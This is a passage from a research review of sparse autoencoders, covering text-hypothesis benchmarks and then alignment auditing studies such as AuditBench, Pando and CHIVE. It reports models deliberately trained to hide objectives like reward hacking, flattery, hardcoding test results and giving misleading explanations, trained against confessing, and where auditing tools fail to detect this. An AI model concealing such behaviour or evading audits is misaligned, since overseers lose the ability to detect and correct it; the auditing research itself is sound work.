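| Dataset | Outcome | Training texts | Validation | Held-out |
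|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | which of two headlines for one article got the higher click rate | 8,800 pairs | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| Yelp | a restaurant review's rating, from 1 to 5 stars | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Congress | the party of the speaker | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |

The method found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks and headlines asking the reader a question got fewer. It also found that Republicans were more likely to discuss illegal immigration and Democrats were more likely to criticise tax breaks for the wealthy.

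Movva and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a description inherits the predictive power of its feature. Let Z now be 1 if a single feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 if the description fits the text, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. They measure predictive power by the separation score

S(Z) = | E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] |

and define S(Ẑ) in the same way. Then

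S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Z = 0), P(Ẑ = 0))

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the description.

The theorem explains the order of the steps but guarantees little at realistic values. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts, its description also fits 10%, and precision and recall are both 0.84. Then δ is 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. If the feature's separation score is 0.15, the lower bound is negative, so the description might predict nothing. All but one of the method's successful hypotheses about headlines have separation scores of 0.16 or less, so the evidence for them has to come from the test on new texts.

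### How many hypotheses held up

The researchers put all 20 descriptions for a dataset into one regression on the held-out texts. They counted a description as valid if its coefficient was significant at p < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. False positives should therefore be very rare.

They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics, which a language model then names. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model, asks it for hypotheses, and then asks for new ones based on the examples it got wrong.

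| Method | Headlines: valid (AUC) | Yelp: valid (R²) | Congress: valid (AUC) | Total valid, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the 20 descriptions together explain. HypotheSAEs has a large lead in valid hypotheses, but its lead in prediction is much smaller and disappears on Yelp.

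### Outcome labels and concept labels

HypotheSAEs uses outcome labels, but no labels for concepts such as "surprise" or "illegal immigration". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise distinguishes extracting SAE features, which needs no labels, from HypotheSAEs, which analyses a labelled dataset. HypotheSAEs uses the outcome labels to select features. The labels also influence the SAE, because the researchers chose its size and number of active features by how well the selected features predicted validation outcomes.

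| Method | Source of candidate concepts | Outcome labels used to create them | Outcome labels used to select them | Labelled training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE features | only to tune the SAE | yes | all |
| BERTopic | clusters of embeddings | none | yes | all |
| NLParam | neurons trained on the outcome | yes | yes | up to 20,000 |
| HypoGeniC | a language model reading labelled examples | yes | yes | up to 20,000 |

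NLParam and HypoGeniC were limited to 20,000 texts because they have a language model judge every training text, and running either on all the Yelp reviews would have cost more than $500. Movva and colleagues allowed these methods up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method, HypotheSAEs, and gave them more examples than their inventors had used. This budget was generous, but the two methods still used only a tenth of the labels that HypotheSAEs used on Yelp, and less than a fifth on Congress.

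Headlines gives the fairest comparison in this respect, because its training set fits within the limit. HypotheSAEs also has its largest lead there, so the missing labels can't explain its whole advantage. But HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage on every dataset because it used GPT-4o-mini to generate its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to generate its descriptions.

BERTopic is the method most like HypotheSAEs in how it uses labels, since both generate candidates without the outcome and then select among them with the same kind of regression. On Headlines, BERTopic found one valid hypothesis and HypotheSAEs found 15, probably because BERTopic assigns each text to a topic, while several SAE features can be active on one headline. Clicks may depend more on a headline's tone than on its topic.

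The final version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also compares the SAE with three replacements, leaving the rest of the method largely unchanged. The replacements were selecting entries of the raw embeddings, selecting principal components, and training a network with 20 hidden neurons to predict the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 valid hypotheses, compared with 45 for the SAE. The descriptions also matched SAE features better, with an average F1 of 0.84 against 0.64 for the best replacement.

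This is a rare case in which features fitted to labels did worse than SAE features. The network's 20 neurons were trained on the same outcome that the hypotheses had to predict, but that training doesn't encourage each neuron to represent a single describable concept, and the neurons' descriptions tended to be generic. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the SAEs provided between 288 and 4,096 features to choose from and the network provided only 20. A larger supervised network with a sparsity penalty would be a stronger baseline.

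The SAE loses information, as it did in the probing experiments. On Headlines, a regression on all the SAE features had an AUC 0.08 lower than one on the raw embeddings, so the embeddings are the better choice for someone who only wants to predict clicks. The ranking changes when the output must be a list of concepts in words. This supports Peng and colleagues' distinction better than a comparison between separate studies would, because the data and the outcome are the same.

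### What each score can reward wrongly

Prediction on new texts is the most objective test of a hypothesis, but a hypothesis can score well by restating the outcome. One of HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses about Yelp reviews was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This explains 67% of the variation in ratings but gives a restaurant owner no useful information. Movva and colleagues point this out, although some of their own hypotheses have the same problem, such as "Mentions dissatisfaction or criticism of service, staff, or management", which explains 61%.

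Counting significant coefficients is meant to penalise redundant hypotheses, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can detect small differences between descriptions that mean nearly the same thing. Six of the 15 valid Yelp hypotheses from HypotheSAEs concern poor service or badly behaved staff, and two concern enthusiastic punctuation.

A hypothesis can also have a significant coefficient when it is practically useless by itself. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" counts as valid for Congress, but its separation score is 0.01 and its AUC is 0.50. It improves the prediction only when the regression also includes the other 19 hypotheses.

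Even a strong and reliable predictor may have an uninteresting explanation. Among the valid hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" best predicted a Republican speaker, with a separation score of 0.30. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans held the majority, so the phrase probably reflects which party ran the Senate's schedule. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses such cases by selecting features that predict the outcome after accounting for variables that the researcher names. This requires the values of those variables for every text, which increases the number of labels needed, and someone has to suspect the explanation beforehand.

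Headlines has an advantage here because Upworthy, the site that ran the headlines, showed readers one of the versions at random. Differences in clicks are therefore caused by the headlines. The concept in the description may not have caused them, since a headline that mentions surprise may differ from the other version in other ways.

To measure how well each method recovered known topics, Movva and colleagues constructed outcomes from existing categories. In one test, a Wikipedia article had the outcome 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise. Each method proposed five hypotheses, which the researchers matched to the topics. They repeated this with 15 Wikipedia topics and with five topics of bills in Congress.

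| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics (F1) | Wikipedia, 15 topics (F1) | Bills, 5 topics (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

BERTopic came close in this test, especially on the bills, where GPT-4o judged its hypotheses more similar in meaning to the true topics (0.88 against 0.78). The two methods that used the outcome to create their candidates did badly. The outcome combines five unrelated topics, so it gives little help in separating them.

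Scoring against a reference list penalises a hypothesis for being broader or narrower than the entry it matches. For the topic of Atlantic tropical cyclones, HypotheSAEs produced the hypothesis "is about hurricanes or tropical storms". GPT-4o rated the two as the same concept, but the F1 was only 0.52. The researchers reduced such mismatches by adjusting which example texts they gave GPT-4o, so that the descriptions were about as broad as Wikipedia's topics. They also asked for exactly as many hypotheses as there were topics. Someone exploring a new dataset has no list to adjust to and doesn't know how many concepts to expect.

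Scores for novelty depend on what earlier researchers tried. For Congress, Movva and colleagues compared their hypotheses with 300 short phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party. The phrase counts alone had an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 valid hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant. For Headlines, they started from five hypotheses that another study had produced with a language model. These had an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

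These results show that the older lists were incomplete. But a more exact version of an old finding can pass this test as easily as a new idea. For example, the earlier study had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats, and HypotheSAEs produced the concept "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". The concept is more informative because it includes the speaker's attitude, but few political scientists would consider it new.

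Human ratings can measure whether a finding is worth having, which the other scores can't. Three researchers rated the valid hypotheses for Headlines and Congress. By majority vote, 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were helpful, 29 were interpretable, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second, with seven that were both. It had only 11 valid hypotheses on these datasets, so the shares are closer than the counts, at 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64% for BERTopic. The raters didn't see the Yelp results, where the repetition is worst. Such ratings can also favour hypotheses that sound plausible over surprising ones that are equally well supported.

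All of these scores depend on the describer as well as the SAE, so a poor describer could make a good SAE feature look like a failed hypothesis. On Yelp, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each of 20 features ten times. The best-matching descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst-matching ones explained 61%. For one feature, the best description was about disputes over bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variation by itself. The worst description of the same feature was about the restaurant responding to a complaint and explained almost none.

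### Testing every feature

HypotheSAEs uses outcome labels to narrow thousands of features down to 20 before the final test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a paper on statistical methods for economists, instead describes generating hypotheses by training an SAE on an outside collection of text, before anyone looks at the data being studied. A formal statistical analysis then tests many of these hypotheses together.

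This way, the outcome plays no part in creating hypotheses, but testing many hypotheses makes each one harder to establish. Applying Movva and colleagues' correction to all 4,096 features of the Congress SAE would lower the significance threshold from 0.0025 to about 0.000012. Detecting an effect of the same size would then take roughly twice as many held-out texts. However, researchers wouldn't need a separate training set to select features, and they could report which concepts had no detectable effect.

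### Could a probe or a language model do as well?

A supervised probe can also find a concept nobody was looking for, as logistic regression did with the full stops in ChatGPT's texts. Marks cites this kind of result as a reason to give SAEs less credit, though he adds that reading a probe this way is arguably interpretability too. He isn't sure interpretability is useful at all for discovering spurious correlations.

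A probe is probably easier to interpret when it relies on one cue than on many. If one cue dominates, as the full stop did, it will be obvious from the texts or tokens that the probe scores highest. No single hypothesis about headlines had an AUC above 0.59 with any method, so a probe trained on clicks would have to combine many weak cues in one direction. Its highest-scoring headlines might mention surprise, embarrassment and videos all at once, and a reader would struggle to separate these cues, which SAE features show one by one.

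Detecting AI-written text also shows that one task can involve both known and unknown concepts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for linguistic cues that distinguish AI-generated text and then builds classifiers from them. "Written by an AI" is a known concept with labels, whereas the cues are unknown. SAEs could therefore score badly on this dataset if the measure is accuracy, and well if it is the number of useful cues found. Peng and colleagues' distinction applies to the question a researcher asks, so the designers of a benchmark have to state which question it scores.

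Language models are the more serious competition, because they can read the texts and propose concepts directly. The closest baseline to this in Movva and colleagues' study is HypoGeniC, which found fewer than half as many valid hypotheses as HypotheSAEs. But HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better, using a tenth as many labelled reviews. Movva and colleagues argue that a language model can take in only a few examples at a time and reasons about them imperfectly. They tested this in early 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, which is now a very weak baseline. Another commenter in the discussion with Marks compared SAEs to clustering and thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

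More recently, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to look for ways in which one language model's answers differ from another's. One hypothesis was that Grok 4's answers often contain polite requests for more context. A post on the same project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that Grok 4 is more careful than other frontier models to state its assumptions. Another hypothesis was that answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contain corrupted characters. The corruption could come from the model or from how someone saved its answers, and testing more answers saved in the same way couldn't distinguish the two.

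A current language model would be a fairer baseline if it could read several hundred labelled texts and propose, say, 200 concepts. The same regression could then select 20 of these concepts and 20 SAE features, using equal numbers of outcome labels, and the same judge could mark the held-out texts. This would show whether the SAE contributes concepts that the language model doesn't propose. Pooling both sets of candidates would also show how many of the selected hypotheses came from each.

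The SAE would probably still be faster and cheaper. On Congress, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices, while HypoGeniC took nearly ten hours and cost $11.02 on a much smaller training set. Both prices are low enough that the quality of the hypotheses should matter more. The difference becomes important when there are thousands of candidate concepts. Judging 114,000 speeches against 4,096 concepts would take about 467 million language model judgements, whereas the SAE computes all its features for a speech in one pass.

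## Finding behaviours hidden in a model

HypotheSAEs had an outcome to predict, such as clicks, but no list of the concepts behind it. Someone auditing a language model may have no outcome to predict, only the model and a suspicion that something is wrong with it. Auditing games imitate this situation because the investigator doesn't know which behaviour the researchers have trained the model to hide.

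Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their model to conceal its objective, which was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective.

That is encouraging, but one game with four teams is very weak evidence about any single tool. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and a team may have succeeded more because of its members than because of its tools. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

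Researchers can have AI agents play auditing games as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of test conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. The 2026 benchmarks also use language models as investigators, and compare the results these models get with different tools.

### Labels that only the designer has

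An investigator who doesn't know that a model secretly favours Russia's interests can't produce the labels that DAS or a probe would need to find this out. Only the designer has those labels, so no method can be trained for the test the way DAS is in MIB. This doesn't affect an SAE, which is trained without labels.

Supervised methods can still be used if they were trained on other labels, as activation oracles are. An investigator who already suspects a behaviour can also write examples of it and train a probe to check. But the suspicion has to come from somewhere else, and finding the right one is most of the task.

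### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

Each behaviour was planted in two ways. One set of models was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set was trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour.

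Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them without the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, with the training method KTO. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

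The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge model finds the planted behaviour in any of them. It gets 16 attempts at each combination of target and tool. Wrong guesses are not penalised, which is more lenient than a real audit, where someone would have to follow up each guess.

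| Additional tool | Reads or changes internal vectors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-message sampling or forced openings, with prompts by the investigator | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling, with prompts by a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with prompts by a helper model | no | 51.6% |
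| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format. User-message sampling makes the target write what a user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it was trained on. A forced opening supplies the first words of the target's answer.

The SAE tool used public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. It recorded the 50 most active features, with their descriptions, for each token of 50 fixed prompts. A language model then discarded features about syntax and any position where the remaining features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs helped little on any type of target.

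Averages over the five tools that use internal vectors depend heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate from an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | rewritten answers only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | rewritten answers only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
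| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the average effect over the whole benchmark is about zero. Anyone who had studied only the first group would have concluded that internal tools help.

The training method also affects comparisons between tools that don't use internal vectors. Text completion with a helper model succeeded on more than 80% of the targets trained on documents, probably because it makes the target write the kind of text it learned the behaviour from. On the targets trained with KTO on conversations, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

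### Tuning and the investigator's skill

In AuditBench, the investigator does not know which behaviour is hidden in a target model, but the researchers used this information for some targets to tune the tools. They chose the steering strengths and the SAE tool's filter on 12 targets, covering six of the 14 behaviours, by checking whether the output gave evidence of the known behaviour. The reported results include these 12 targets.

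One of them, the target trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, is the main success for SAEs. The investigator identified it in only 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat but in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, whose features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles reached 14 of 16 on the same target, and two of the tools with a helper model reached 15. A separate average for the eight behaviours not used in tuning would be better evidence.

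The number and quality of queries also differ between tools. A helper model can write 100 prompts in one call, and the investigator can give it a hint to direct it towards a suspected behaviour. The SAE tool returns the same features every time. Some of the 20-point gap between them therefore comes from more and better queries.

Text completion shows how much a tool's packaging can matter. The investigator succeeded in about 35% of attempts when it had to write the prompts and in 58% when a helper wrote them, with the same access to the target. In two thirds of the attempts without a helper, it never used text completion. The low SAE scores might also be due more to the packaging than to the features.

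Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty had the opposite problem, because the steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false leads.

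A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same features. It might also need them less, so the gap between tools could widen or narrow.

### Pando

If a model reveals its hidden behaviour when asked in the right way, an interpretability tool can seem useful just because it led the investigator to ask. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with a benchmark that fixes the number of queries and uses models trained to explain themselves honestly, misleadingly or not at all.

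Each of the 720 models is a version of Gemma-2 2B that answers yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as colour, price and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Some models are trained to add an honest explanation ("yes, because...") that names the fields they use, and others to add a misleading one that names fields unrelated to the rule.

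The investigator gets ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten answered inputs, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

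0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The term I measures how much the tool's output adds to what everything else reveals about the answer. When an honest explanation fully determines the answer, I is zero and no tool can help.

These are the results, in per cent, averaged over all scenarios and rule sizes:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
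|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a vote among decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The gradient method measures how strongly the choice between yes and no reacts to a small change in each input word. With Δ for the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and e_t for the input vector of word t, the score of a word is

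s_t = ‖∂Δ/∂e_t‖

A field's importance is the sum of its words' scores. Relevance patching works similarly but changes how the calculation passes back through the network. Neither method needs labels showing which fields matter.

When the model explained itself honestly, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only relevance patching and gradients reliably beat the baseline of ten answers, by about 3 to 5 points, while SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not.

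However, that baseline is rather weak. The last row of the table comes from a program that samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and combines their votes. Averaged over the three kinds of explanation, it scores 77.3 without access to the model's internals, compared with 74.3 for GPT-5.1 on the same information and 77.1 for GPT-5.1 with gradients. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the program assumes that the rule is a tree, which GPT-5.1 wasn't told. But it shows that the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them. The theorem is about the best possible predictor, and a tool can help a weaker one without revealing anything new. Relevance patching averages 79.3, which is about 5 points above the GPT-5.1 baseline and 2 above the tree program.

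The budget of ten answers also determines which rules a tool can help with. A rule with one field is easy to guess from ten examples, and the baseline predicts 94% of answers. A rule with four fields has 16 possible paths through the tree, so ten examples leave at least six unseen, and every method scores around 60%. Relevance patching has its largest lead on rules with two fields, where it scores 90% against 84% with no explanation. With three answered inputs instead of ten, its average lead grows to about 10 points.

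Accuracy also doesn't capture everything the tool finds. For rules with four fields, relevance patching had an F1 of 57% for naming the right fields, compared with 34% for the baseline. But their accuracies differed by less than 4 points because the investigator still couldn't work out the thresholds.

To understand why the tools differ, Zhong and colleagues analysed what explains the variation in the scores each tool gives to fields. For relevance patching, whether the field is in the rule accounts for 56% of the variation beyond the field's identity and value, compared with 0.1% for the SAE method in the table. Logit lens scores mostly reflect which field is being scored. SAE features can evidently represent that a car is black without indicating whether the model's behaviour depends on the car's colour.

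These results don't show that SAEs can't find a hidden rule. The benchmark uses the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which existed long before anyone trained these rules into the models, so they may have no feature for a new combination of colour and price. The gradient methods also start with useful information, because they use the fact that the choice to explain is between "yes" and "no". But the SAE method in the table uses the same gradient and still gains nothing.

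Zhong and colleagues let an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tested 78 versions, including some with SAE features, and found no new source of information. It developed them only on the car models without explanations, so the other scenarios are a cleaner test than AuditBench, where tuning and scoring overlapped. On those other scenarios, the best version scored 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching.

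### A target hidden from the investigator

In both benchmarks, the designer chooses a target and hides it from the investigator, and the score measures how well the investigator's answer matches it. In Pando, the investigator knows that the target is a set of one to four of ten named fields, which leaves 385 possible answers. AuditBench doesn't restrict the possible answers, but it still counts only one as correct.

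An investigator can therefore report a real behaviour and still score zero. Sheshadri and colleagues found an example when they had a language model search 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. Some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, almost always with KTO-trained models, because of an error in the training data. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. If an investigator had reported this fault in the original models, the benchmark would have counted the attempt as a failure.

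Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in its internal vectors even when the prompt is unrelated. For example, an investigator studying one of the models that hide a secret word can look at the internal vector just before the model answers and pick out a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

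Mixing in other training data should weaken these traces. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on several models, including some that hid a word or the user's gender. The fine-tuning data for those models was 90% general chat, to weaken the traces. In AuditBench, ordinary conversations make up half the data for the targets trained on conversations. But even a well-diluted behaviour was still added on purpose, in a short period of training at the end.

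### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that language models already have. Their method, CHIVE, gets its answers from experiments instead of a designer's record:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
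3. Have an agent edit the prompt in different ways, run the model again, and measure how the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, a user asked Gemma-3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the arguments "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

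The experiments provide labels for a prediction test. Each claim in the test is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits the agent thought worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's internal vectors. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and a natural-language autoencoder, which produces a written description of a vector. None of them had trained on labels for these behaviours. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors, on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3 27B:

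| Predictor's information | Opus 4.8 (AUC) | GPT-5.5 (AUC) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3 8B. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of vectors per call, and had another model try to improve the prompts overnight, but found no benefit.

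The predictors did use the tools' output. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one example, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and called a function for a channel named "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different function, and replacing it there stopped the behaviour. The descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name from memory and that replacing it in the prompt wouldn't change the behaviour.

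The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. This resembles the result in Pando, where SAE features represented the fields but not their role in the decision. Interchange interventions are designed to test this kind of connection, but Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude interventions because a predictor that can change the prompt or the internal vectors could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

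They contrast their result with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools have clearly helped. AuditBench doesn't really support this contrast for SAEs, which provided little benefit there too. The contrast fits activation oracles better, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools on average made results worse on the KTO-trained targets.

Researchers can also train a predictor directly on labels from the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 labelled claims about its own behaviour. On behaviours it hadn't seen in training, it came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. However, Llama-3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same kind of data. So Qwen apparently learned general patterns in how it responds, and there was no sign that it used its own internal state.

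### Credit for a cause that no designer named

CHIVE goes further than the auditing games towards rewarding the discovery of variables that nobody specified in advance. For example, an agent proposed that argument names suggesting a range caused the model to make an arithmetic mistake, and the model's responses confirmed this.

People still influenced which behaviours entered the test. Karvonen and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions and examples for flagging unexpected behaviour until the results seemed interesting and varied. A behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of responses and look odd to a reader, which excluded anything visible only inside the model. They also kept only claims with a concrete cause. This filter doesn't explain the negative result, because the tools were no more useful on all 4,433 unfiltered claims.

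A more important restriction is that every claim already names the edit. The predictor only has to judge a proposed cause, so a tool gets no credit for suggesting a cause the agent never tested. Peng and colleagues argued for SAEs as a way to find unknown concepts, and CHIVE doesn't test that.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that good suggestions are easy to get without such tools. They took four behaviours that researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to explain, described each one to older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 60% of attempts.

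Four cases are too few to settle this, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Lindsey and colleagues had already described one of the cases, rhyme planning in poetry, so the Claude models' training data may have included accounts of it. The researchers also accept that tools can usefully suggest what a fine-tuned model is hiding, which is the task in AuditBench.

CHIVE could be extended to test suggestions as well. Each investigator would read the conversation, with or without a tool, and propose the same number of prompt edits before anyone ran an experiment. An edit would earn credit if it changed the behaviour by at least 50 points, whether or not anybody had thought of it before. The judges that already screen out edits that make several changes at once would be essential, because deleting the whole prompt would stop almost any behaviour.

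Even this version couldn't score a cause that no prompt edit isolates, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues think interpretability tools would be most valuable in such cases, because there is no other way to check the answer. They treat failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones. This is reasonable for tools that only read internal vectors, but it doesn't show how well a tool would do if it could also intervene on them.
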